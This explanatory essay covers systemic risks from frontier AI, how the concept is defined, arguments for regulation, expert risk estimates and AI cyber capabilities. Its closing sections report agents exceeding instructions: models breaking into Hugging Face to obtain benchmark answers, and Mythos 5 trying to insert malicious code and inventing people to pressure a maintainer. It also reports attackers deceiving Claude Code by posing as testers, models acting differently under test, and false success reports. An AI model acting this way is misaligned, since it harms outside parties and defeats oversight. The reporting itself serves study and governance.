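# Systemic Risks of Frontier AI as Grounds for Governance: Cyberattack, Misuse, Democratic Manipulation and Inequality

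## What makes a risk from frontier AI systemic?

In the broadest sense, a systemic risk from AI is the possibility that the most capable AI systems will do harm on the scale of a whole economy or society. Governments, AI companies and international bodies cite these risks when they argue for rules on AI. They often cite four kinds of harm: cyberattacks, other crimes (including building weapons), manipulation of democratic politics, and growing inequality. But "systemic" has at least three meanings in these debates, and a harm can be systemic in one sense but not in another.

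### Frontier models, agents, misuse and uplift

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, analysing images and producing software. Developers train it on very large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them. In July 2025, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, guidance for frontier companies that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

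An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among the things agents can do. (The report is a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, in a series that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.) An agent can do work that a chatbot would leave to the user.

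Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime. Bengio and colleagues call it "malicious use" and distinguish it from malfunctions, in which a system causes unintended harm.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. Researchers measure it by giving some people access to a model and comparing their performance with that of people who have, say, only the internet. If 20 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 26 out of another 100 complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is six percentage points. Reporting only that 26% of novices succeeded with AI would make its contribution seem much larger than it was.

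### Failure that spreads: the meaning in finance

Bank regulators were using the term "systemic risk" long before it reached AI policy. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined it in a report for the G20's finance ministers, described in Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance*. The International Association of Deposit Insurers uses the same definition in its glossary entry, *Systemic Risk*. Under this definition, a risk is systemic if part of the financial system could stop working properly and interrupt financial services, and the interruption could seriously damage the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and services outside finance. If one bank collapses and its customers simply move to another, its owners lose money but the loss is not systemic.

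The textbook chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* distinguishes two models of how this happens, the domino and the tsunami. In the domino model, one failing institution drags down its lenders, which then drag down their own lenders. In the tsunami model, a single shock hits many institutions at once, even if they have no dealings with each other.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a study for the EU's financial stability watchdog, trace such crises to five sources:

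- Liquidity mismatches: a bank owes money on demand but holds assets that it cannot sell quickly.
- Common exposures: many institutions have made the same bet.
- Interconnectedness: institutions hold claims on one another.
- Lack of substitutes: nobody else can take over a service when its provider fails.
- Leverage: investors who have borrowed heavily must all sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further.

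They then judge that the difficulty of monitoring AI systems contributes to all five sources, while the small number of AI providers and the similarity of their models contribute to four each. Similarity matters because, if many banks rely on one model, a flaw in it leads them all to make the same mistake at the same time. Traditional stress tests, which map what banks owe each other, would not capture this risk well, because it can arise even when the banks owe each other nothing.

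Cecchetti and colleagues record which links they think exist but do not measure them, and they point out that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four. The historical record for at least one feature, speed, is fairly mild. Flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices plunge within minutes, have so far affected few institutions, and prices soon recovered.

These economists also include malicious use in their list of features. Criminals could defraud far more people at once, hostile states could attack payment systems, and a viral deepfake could start a bank run. The economists therefore treat misuse as one way a systemic crisis can begin, not as a separate kind of risk.

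### Large-scale harm from the most advanced models: the meaning in EU law

EU law has two definitions of systemic risk, one for finance and one for AI. The regulations that set up the European Systemic Risk Board use the financial definition, as *Main concepts* from Luxembourg's central bank (BCL) explains. The AI definition, in point 65 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, sets three conditions that a risk must meet.

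The first condition is that the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which point 64 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The third is that this impact can spread at scale across the value chain, from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to their users.

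This idea of spreading is looser than the financial one. Much like the tsunami, a flaw in a model can reach every product that contains the model without one victim's loss causing another's. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, does mention a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community, at the end of a long list, after weapons, hacking, self-copying models, discrimination and disinformation.

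The condition on origin has no counterpart in finance. A hacking skill that only the best model has today may be present in dozens of cheap models two years from now. Society would probably face more danger then, yet on a strict reading the risk would no longer be specific to the frontier. The condition makes sense as a way of choosing which companies to regulate, but it is much less convincing as a description of where the danger lies. Experts treated it as a way of choosing companies when they drafted the European Commission's chapter, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under this part of the Act.

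In a 2025 paper, the subject of Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis finds the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and partly redundant. The worry is that a company could admit that a risk is significant and still deny that it is systemic.

### How the Code of Practice applies the EU definition

The EU's code of practice partly addresses that worry. The European Commission (2025) presents *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Appendix 1 of the code's safety and security chapter turns the legal definition into a procedure.

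A company begins with five broad types of risk, which are the same five areas of harm that the Act names. The experts add examples for it to draw on. These range from major accidents and attacks on privacy to threats to democratic processes, economic security, the environment and non-human welfare, and they include concentration of power. The company then examines the nature of each candidate risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they restate the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can propagate at scale across the value chain. Six more characteristics count as contributing:

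- Capability: the risk grows as models become more capable, or first appears at the frontier.
- Reach: the risk grows as use of the model spreads.
- Speed: the harm can arrive faster than people can respond to it.
- Cascading: the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Irreversibility: the damage is permanent, or takes extraordinary effort, time or money to repair.
- Asymmetry: a few people or events can cause damage out of all proportion to their number.

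Appendix 1 does not weight these six characteristics or set a minimum number that a risk must show. A chain reaction, which is central to systemic risk in finance, is therefore optional here. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid could plausibly show all six. A gradual shift of income from workers to shareholders would grow with the model's reach and might be hard to undo, but it would not be fast. Whether it is asymmetric depends on whether a handful of AI companies count as the "few people".

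The experts also single out four specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
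- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Every company that signs the chapter must analyse these four, whatever it thinks of the definition. It must also set measurable levels of model capability for each of them and use those levels to judge whether the risk is acceptable. That closes off Karathanasis's loophole for the four. It stays open for everything else, because there the company itself decides, after its own analysis, whether a risk from its model is systemic. Economic security and concentration of power are in this second group, and inequality as such does not appear in the appendix at all. (The legal duties that follow from the definition are a separate subject.)

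### Effects of widespread use: the meaning in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They note that the EU AI Act uses the term differently. In their glossary, they describe systemic risks as arising from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is nearly the opposite of the Act's first condition, which is that a risk be specific to capabilities.

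Bengio and colleagues then divide the risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content such as fraud and fake sexual images, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include only effects on the labour market and the erosion of human autonomy, for example when people lose skills that they have handed over to a machine. They discuss inequality as part of the labour-market risk, out of concern that AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital and widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

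The table compares how the four domains fare under each meaning.

| Domain | Finance | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Systemic if it disables payments or key institutions | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Other crime and weapons | Mass fraud can feed a crisis | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks specified; illegal content an example to consider | Malicious use |
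| Manipulation of democratic politics | Outside, unless it sets off a financial panic | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Inequality | Outside, except as an indirect influence | Not named; economic security and concentration of power are examples to consider | Systemic risk, under labour-market effects |

No domain has the same status in all three columns. For these four domains, the EU's list and the Safety Report's list barely overlap, so citing them together as agreeing on "the systemic risks of AI" would be misleading.

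It is clearest to use "systemic risk" on its own in a broader version of its financial sense, and to mark the legal sense as "systemic risk in the EU sense". A risk is then systemic if the harm could spread through connected people, firms or institutions until the total far exceeds the first loss. Under this definition, most domains contain both systemic and non-systemic risks. A break-in at one company is an ordinary crime, however skilled the AI behind it, but a break-in at a software supplier on which thousands of companies depend could be systemic. Inequality needs a separate argument because it is less obvious what would spread.

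### Causes and outcomes

The four domains also overlap because they are defined in different ways. Misuse is defined by its cause, which is someone's intent to harm. Cyberattack and manipulation are methods. Inequality is an outcome, and it can result from lawful decisions by firms trying to cut costs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their own categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". For example, they classify manipulation as malicious use, but they also describe AI systems that influence people without anyone planning it, such as by flattering users with answers that fit their existing views.

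The difference affects what evidence is available. A cyberattack has a date, a victim and a perpetrator, even if investigators never find the perpetrator, whereas a change in inequality is visible only in statistics on incomes or wealth, where AI is one influence among many. The difference also makes it harder to add up the harms. If criminals use cloned voices to rob pensioners who have little money, the loss is a cost of AI-enabled crime and also slightly increases inequality, so a total that included it under both headings would count the same money twice.

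## Why would these risks justify public rules?

A large risk needs no public rule if whoever creates it can foresee the harm and will pay for it. The usual case for rules on frontier AI is that this condition fails for four reasons: much of the harm falls on outsiders, outsiders cannot judge how dangerous a model is, a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, and some losses cannot be compensated. Each reason depends on factual assumptions that could prove wrong, and the reasons do not apply equally well to cyberattacks, other misuse, political manipulation and inequality.

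### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a harm that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. Companies have the least reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to a product.

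Suppose three more months of testing would cost a company $50 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, of which $10 million would fall on the company and the rest on others. Society as a whole would gain $150 million from the delay, but the company would lose $40 million, so it releases the model now.

The reasoning holds only if the company could have prevented the harm and if customers and courts are not already penalising it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet and needs no drastic intervention. It uses self-driving cars as an example of companies being penalised for poor safety. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and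 fell behind the more cautious Waymo. The essay contrasts this with social media, where the market did little to correct social harms because nobody can easily trace them to a recommendation algorithm. Political manipulation is probably more like the social media case than the self-driving one.

The market-failure argument for rules fits inequality badly. A worker who loses a job to software is harmed, but so is one who loses it to a cheaper competitor, and economists do not normally call that a market failure. A case for rules on inequality has to rest on other grounds, such as fairness or political power.

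### What outsiders cannot see

Customers could still punish a careless developer if they could recognise one. Developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong during development and how the model performed on internal tests. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers publish only part of this information, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Outsiders cannot check a model by rebuilding it, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

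A panel of 40 scientists similarly argues in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft go through. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share.

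Disclosure rules help only if developers know something worth disclosing, and they may not. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A developer could have published every score without revealing the problem. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. When developers don't know about such problems themselves, there is a stronger case for rules that improve testing than for rules that make companies publish the results they already have.

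### What a cautious company loses

Part of the $50 million in the example is business lost to a less careful rival. If a law makes the rival run the same tests, it can't win customers by skipping them, so testing costs the company less. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that it would not follow if its rivals were exempt.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument. They list American industries in which companies sacrificed safety to compete, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. In their account, such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. Regulation can do this through standards and inspections, liability, or labels that let buyers tell safe products from unsafe ones.

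The argument for public rules requires that safety takes time or money, that buyers do not reward it enough, and that the rules cover the competitors that matter. Voluntary pledges have difficulty meeting the third condition. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026) objects that the US accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. National laws also have difficulty meeting it, because some competitors are abroad and governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic asset.

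### Losses that money cannot repair

Under liability law, a court orders a company to pay for harm after it has caused it, and the prospect of paying makes companies careful beforehand. This deterrent fails if the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or if no payment can restore what people lost. Deaths from an engineered disease would meet both conditions. The United Nations panel also points out that nobody can withdraw access to an open-weight model once a developer has published it.

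Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy is little consolation if the company is powerful enough to do enormous damage first. They take this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

The argument from irreversibility is much weaker for fraud, because most victims lose money that someone could in principle refund. Irreversibility also isn't enough by itself to justify a rule. Someone has to identify the danger early enough to prevent it, which depends on what tests can reveal.

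### Would existing law and better defences be enough?

Hacking, fraud and terrorism are crimes whatever tool the offender uses, and victims can already sue AI companies under ordinary law. Most high-risk sectors, such as aviation and medicine, have regulators whose rules apply whether or not AI is used. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should mostly regulate how people use AI, sector by sector, and should not regulate its development beyond requirements such as transparency.

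They also make a technical argument about misuse. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, because the harmful purpose exists only in the sender's wider plan. A model strict enough to refuse fraudsters would also refuse marketers. They would instead rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would rely on controlling dangerous materials and equipment and screening purchases.

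Existing law may not fully address these risks. Liability is hard to establish when responsibility is split between the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user, and the victim must trace the harm to a design choice that is usually not public. Criminal law deters only offenders whom the police can reach. A sector regulator may also miss a fault in a model that hospitals, banks and schools all use. The case for regulating the model itself depends mainly on how many steps remain between its output and the harm. An attacker who still has to buy materials, run a laboratory or get past a filter might be stopped at any of those steps, but if software can do nearly everything, the model is one of the few places left to intervene.

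### What rules could cost

Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They call these policies nonproliferation and expect them to leave fewer suppliers in the market. This could increase the systemic risk the policies are meant to reduce, because when many products rely on one model, attackers can exploit its weaknesses in all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

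Restrictions can also weaken defenders. Google's fuzzing tools, which look for flaws in software by feeding it unexpected inputs, find security problems more effectively now that they use language models. If developers trained models to be useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose that help while determined attackers trained their own tools. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

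They wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about slow economic effects but not about safety. Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release.

Most of these drawbacks come from restrictions on release rather than duties to test and report, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan favour transparency and auditing. They also grant that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time. But they think nonproliferation delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the frontier. They prefer to build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover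 from harm, through measures such as security testing for hospitals and power grids or payments to people who report software flaws. They admit, however, that the US government has done little of this and is bad at the coordination required. A fair comparison would weigh flawed restrictions against resilience as governments actually deliver it.

Rules might also drive AI development to other countries. Bengio and colleagues list this among the problems that are hard for countries to solve without coordination, though they warn that coordination is slow and limits national experiments. A rule that applies to every model sold in a large market is harder to avoid than one that applies to every laboratory in a country, but it doesn't stop an attacker abroad from using a model from outside that market.

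The hardest objection to answer in general terms is that a risk can be real without a given rule reducing it. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some rules also become outdated quickly. For example, a law may identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them, but developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The four steps can establish that companies left alone will probably take too little care, but showing that a particular measure is worth its cost requires separate evidence.

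### Acting early or waiting for evidence

That evidence is often missing when governments have to decide, because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. In July 2026 the United Nations panel judged the same dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report on this point. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres warned leaders that "the cost of waiting is rising".

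Precaution means restricting something before anyone has proved it harmful. It makes most sense when the possible loss is permanent and the rule is easy to repeal. The encryption controls show that governments can undo a mistaken rule, though not before it has done some damage. The case for waiting is strongest when harm would build up slowly and visibly and evidence is on its way. A gradual rise in inequality fits that description better than a biological attack does.

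However, if companies hold most of the relevant information, a government that waits without asking for it may know little more two years later. This is a reason to start with rules that mainly produce information, such as incident reporting, disclosure of test results and whistleblower protection. Supporters and critics of stronger regulation both tend to accept these rules. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, which are too new for anyone to know how useful they are.

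### What 272 experts expect

While better evidence is lacking, one substitute is to ask specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

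The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in their field, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave one set of estimates for a future with no additional measures against AI risks and another for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

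With no new measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power and 12.8% for false information. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
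- centralisation of power (11%)

All 24 stayed above 5%. It would be wrong to add these figures up, because one disaster could count under several headings.

The experts also considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable to these risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and medicine have the same gap between those exposed and those responsible, and that enforced standards, liability and low public tolerance of risk help to bridge it. The researchers conclude on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that AI needs enforceable rules too. This is their own inference, since the survey did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

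### How much weight the estimates bear

The panel was not a random sample of people who know about AI. The researchers contacted 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or put themselves forward. People who study AI risks for a living and volunteer to answer questions about them are probably more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that having experts rate only risks in their own field may raise the figures further.

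The definition of catastrophe is also very loose. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values a life at $100,000, far below the figure regulators in rich countries use. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who read the threshold as a five-year total would count average losses of only $20 billion a year as a catastrophe. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also deliberately left the "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies.

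These experts also have no record of accurate forecasts. Specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than generalist forecasters with good records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the gap partly reflects the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate them. Fry (2025) similarly argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, whose likelihood and impact nobody can calculate.

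The ranking is little more reliable than the percentages. On the five-point scale of expected severity, the top five risks all score between 3.44 and 3.49, too close to say which is worst.

The study shows only that many people who work on these risks do not consider them negligible, and roughly which ones they think would be hard to reduce. For a policy decision, it helps to ask how wrong the experts' estimates could be before the best choice changed. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the experts overestimated the probability tenfold, the expected loss is $1 billion, and if a hundredfold, $100 million. A cheap reporting duty that removed even a few per cent of the risk could be worth having across most of that range. A ban on releasing a whole class of models might pay for itself at the top of the range but be a costly mistake at the bottom.

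## What can frontier models do in a cyberattack, and what have they done?

For cyberattacks, there is better evidence than expert opinion. Researchers can measure how far a model gets when it attacks a practice network, and since late 2025 they have also had real break-ins to study. In tests, the best models now take over whole company networks without human help, as long as nobody is defending them. In some of the real break-ins, people used AI to attack a target they had chosen, while in others an AI agent broke into a system that nobody had told it to attack.

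### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually has four stages. The attacker finds a flaw, such as a programming mistake or a weak password, and uses it to gain entry. The attacker then spreads from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions, and finally causes harm, for example by copying data or shutting something down. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, divides this process into seven steps, four of which are part of spreading.

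Models are very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 companies access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Anthropic's Logan Graham said these partners found "many thousands" of probably serious flaws in a few weeks. In an independent test by the security company XBOW, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos did noticeably worse without a running copy of the target, because many flaws come from how a program is set up rather than from its code.

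Frontier models are worse at staying hidden than at breaking into systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on short tests of attacking networks and of finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion, so this skill barely changed while the others improved.

The harm an attack causes is harder to test. Simulations typically end when the agent controls the network or reaches a protected file, so most evidence about that harm comes from real incidents.

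### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when something fails. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

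Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, as the AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The table gives the results on this range and two others.

| Range | Simulated target | Attempts that completed it |
|---|---|---|
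| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; a later version of it: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | First Mythos Preview: none; later version: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 that finished; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so a rule that required tests only when a company launches a new model could leave a jump of that size undetected.

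The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets in that the agent started inside each network and did not have to break in. Nobody was defending the networks, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Zero Energy removes some of these doubts. The Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Designers had planted a weak route in earlier ranges, but here the models had to find unintended flaws, which they did by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours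 and cost $429, sums that most criminals could afford.

But Zero Energy still had no security staff watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup mistake that gave the models more internal access than the Institute intended, much as if they had already gained a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users.

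OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The Institute considers its results consistent with the rating for both Astra models. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". The disagreement is probably about what counts as hardened, and a network that nobody monitors fits only a loose definition.

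The AI Security Institute points out in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models also ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. This limit may not last long, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and in July 2026 the Institute estimated that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a more recent comparison on three new ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

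### How fast the capability is growing

The Institute measures speed with a separate set of short tasks, ranked by how long a human expert would need to complete them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). In a year, a 16-minute time horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

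Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the test has too few long tasks to measure the margin well. The longest takes a human 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The Institute also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its limit on how much text a model may process per task makes models look weaker than they are. METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, gets a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the general pace does not depend on one laboratory's choice of tasks. Neither doubling time is a forecast or a measure of success against a defended network.

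### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what Booz Allen Hamilton calls the first large-scale espionage campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI". Anthropic said that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and deceived the model by posing as security testers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but said that the model sometimes wrongly reported having found working passwords.

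Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which made the tool, detected the misuse and sells AI for defence. Outside researchers complained that it had not published the technical traces of the attack that would let others check its account. The 80–90% figure is especially hard to assess, because choosing a target may take a minute but matter more than hours of scanning.

The evidence is better for a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, because investigators recovered records from the attacker's own servers. Check Point Research (2026) counts 1,088 messages from the attacker, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Each message produced about five commands on average, which saved the attacker work. But the attacker also sent an average of 32 messages per session, so a person was directing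 the AI throughout.

The start-up Gambit Security, which first published the case, reported that the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data. The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so this figure cannot be a count of people.

Even here the accounts differ on basic points. Check Point describes one operator with a financial motive, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...* refers to a small group. Gambit thought a foreign government might be involved, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, but Gambit lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 among the tools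 used. The number of attackers matters for judging uplift, because one person breaching nine agencies would be much more remarkable than a team doing so. Nobody knows how far either would have got without AI.

There is less evidence for other cases. Amazon's researchers reported in February 2026 that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network, in dozens of countries. Booz Allen also mentions reports from August that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an unnamed Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and urges it to speed up work on both attack and defence, so that claim needs independent support.

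### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In three incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents carried out attacks that nobody intended. Bans on malicious users would not have prevented any of them. In each case, the agent was running inside an AI company or a testing body, without some of the usual safeguards.

The first incident to become public involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a public set of hacking problems. According to Fortune (2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face held the solutions and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intruder before OpenAI identified its own models as the source, so the main facts do not rest on OpenAI's account alone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first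 of its kind" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The AI Security Institute had a similar failure in late July. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately left them connected to the internet. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

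Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, went wrong in this way. That rate is not reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The Institute had also mistakenly made the exercise harder in some runs, which led the agent to treat it as impossible to win within the rules. But some runs with correct instructions also went wrong.

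The model may have mistaken the internet for part of the game. When the AI Security Institute disclosed the incident, it could not yet say how far the agent had believed this, and its early analysis had found evidence for and against. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

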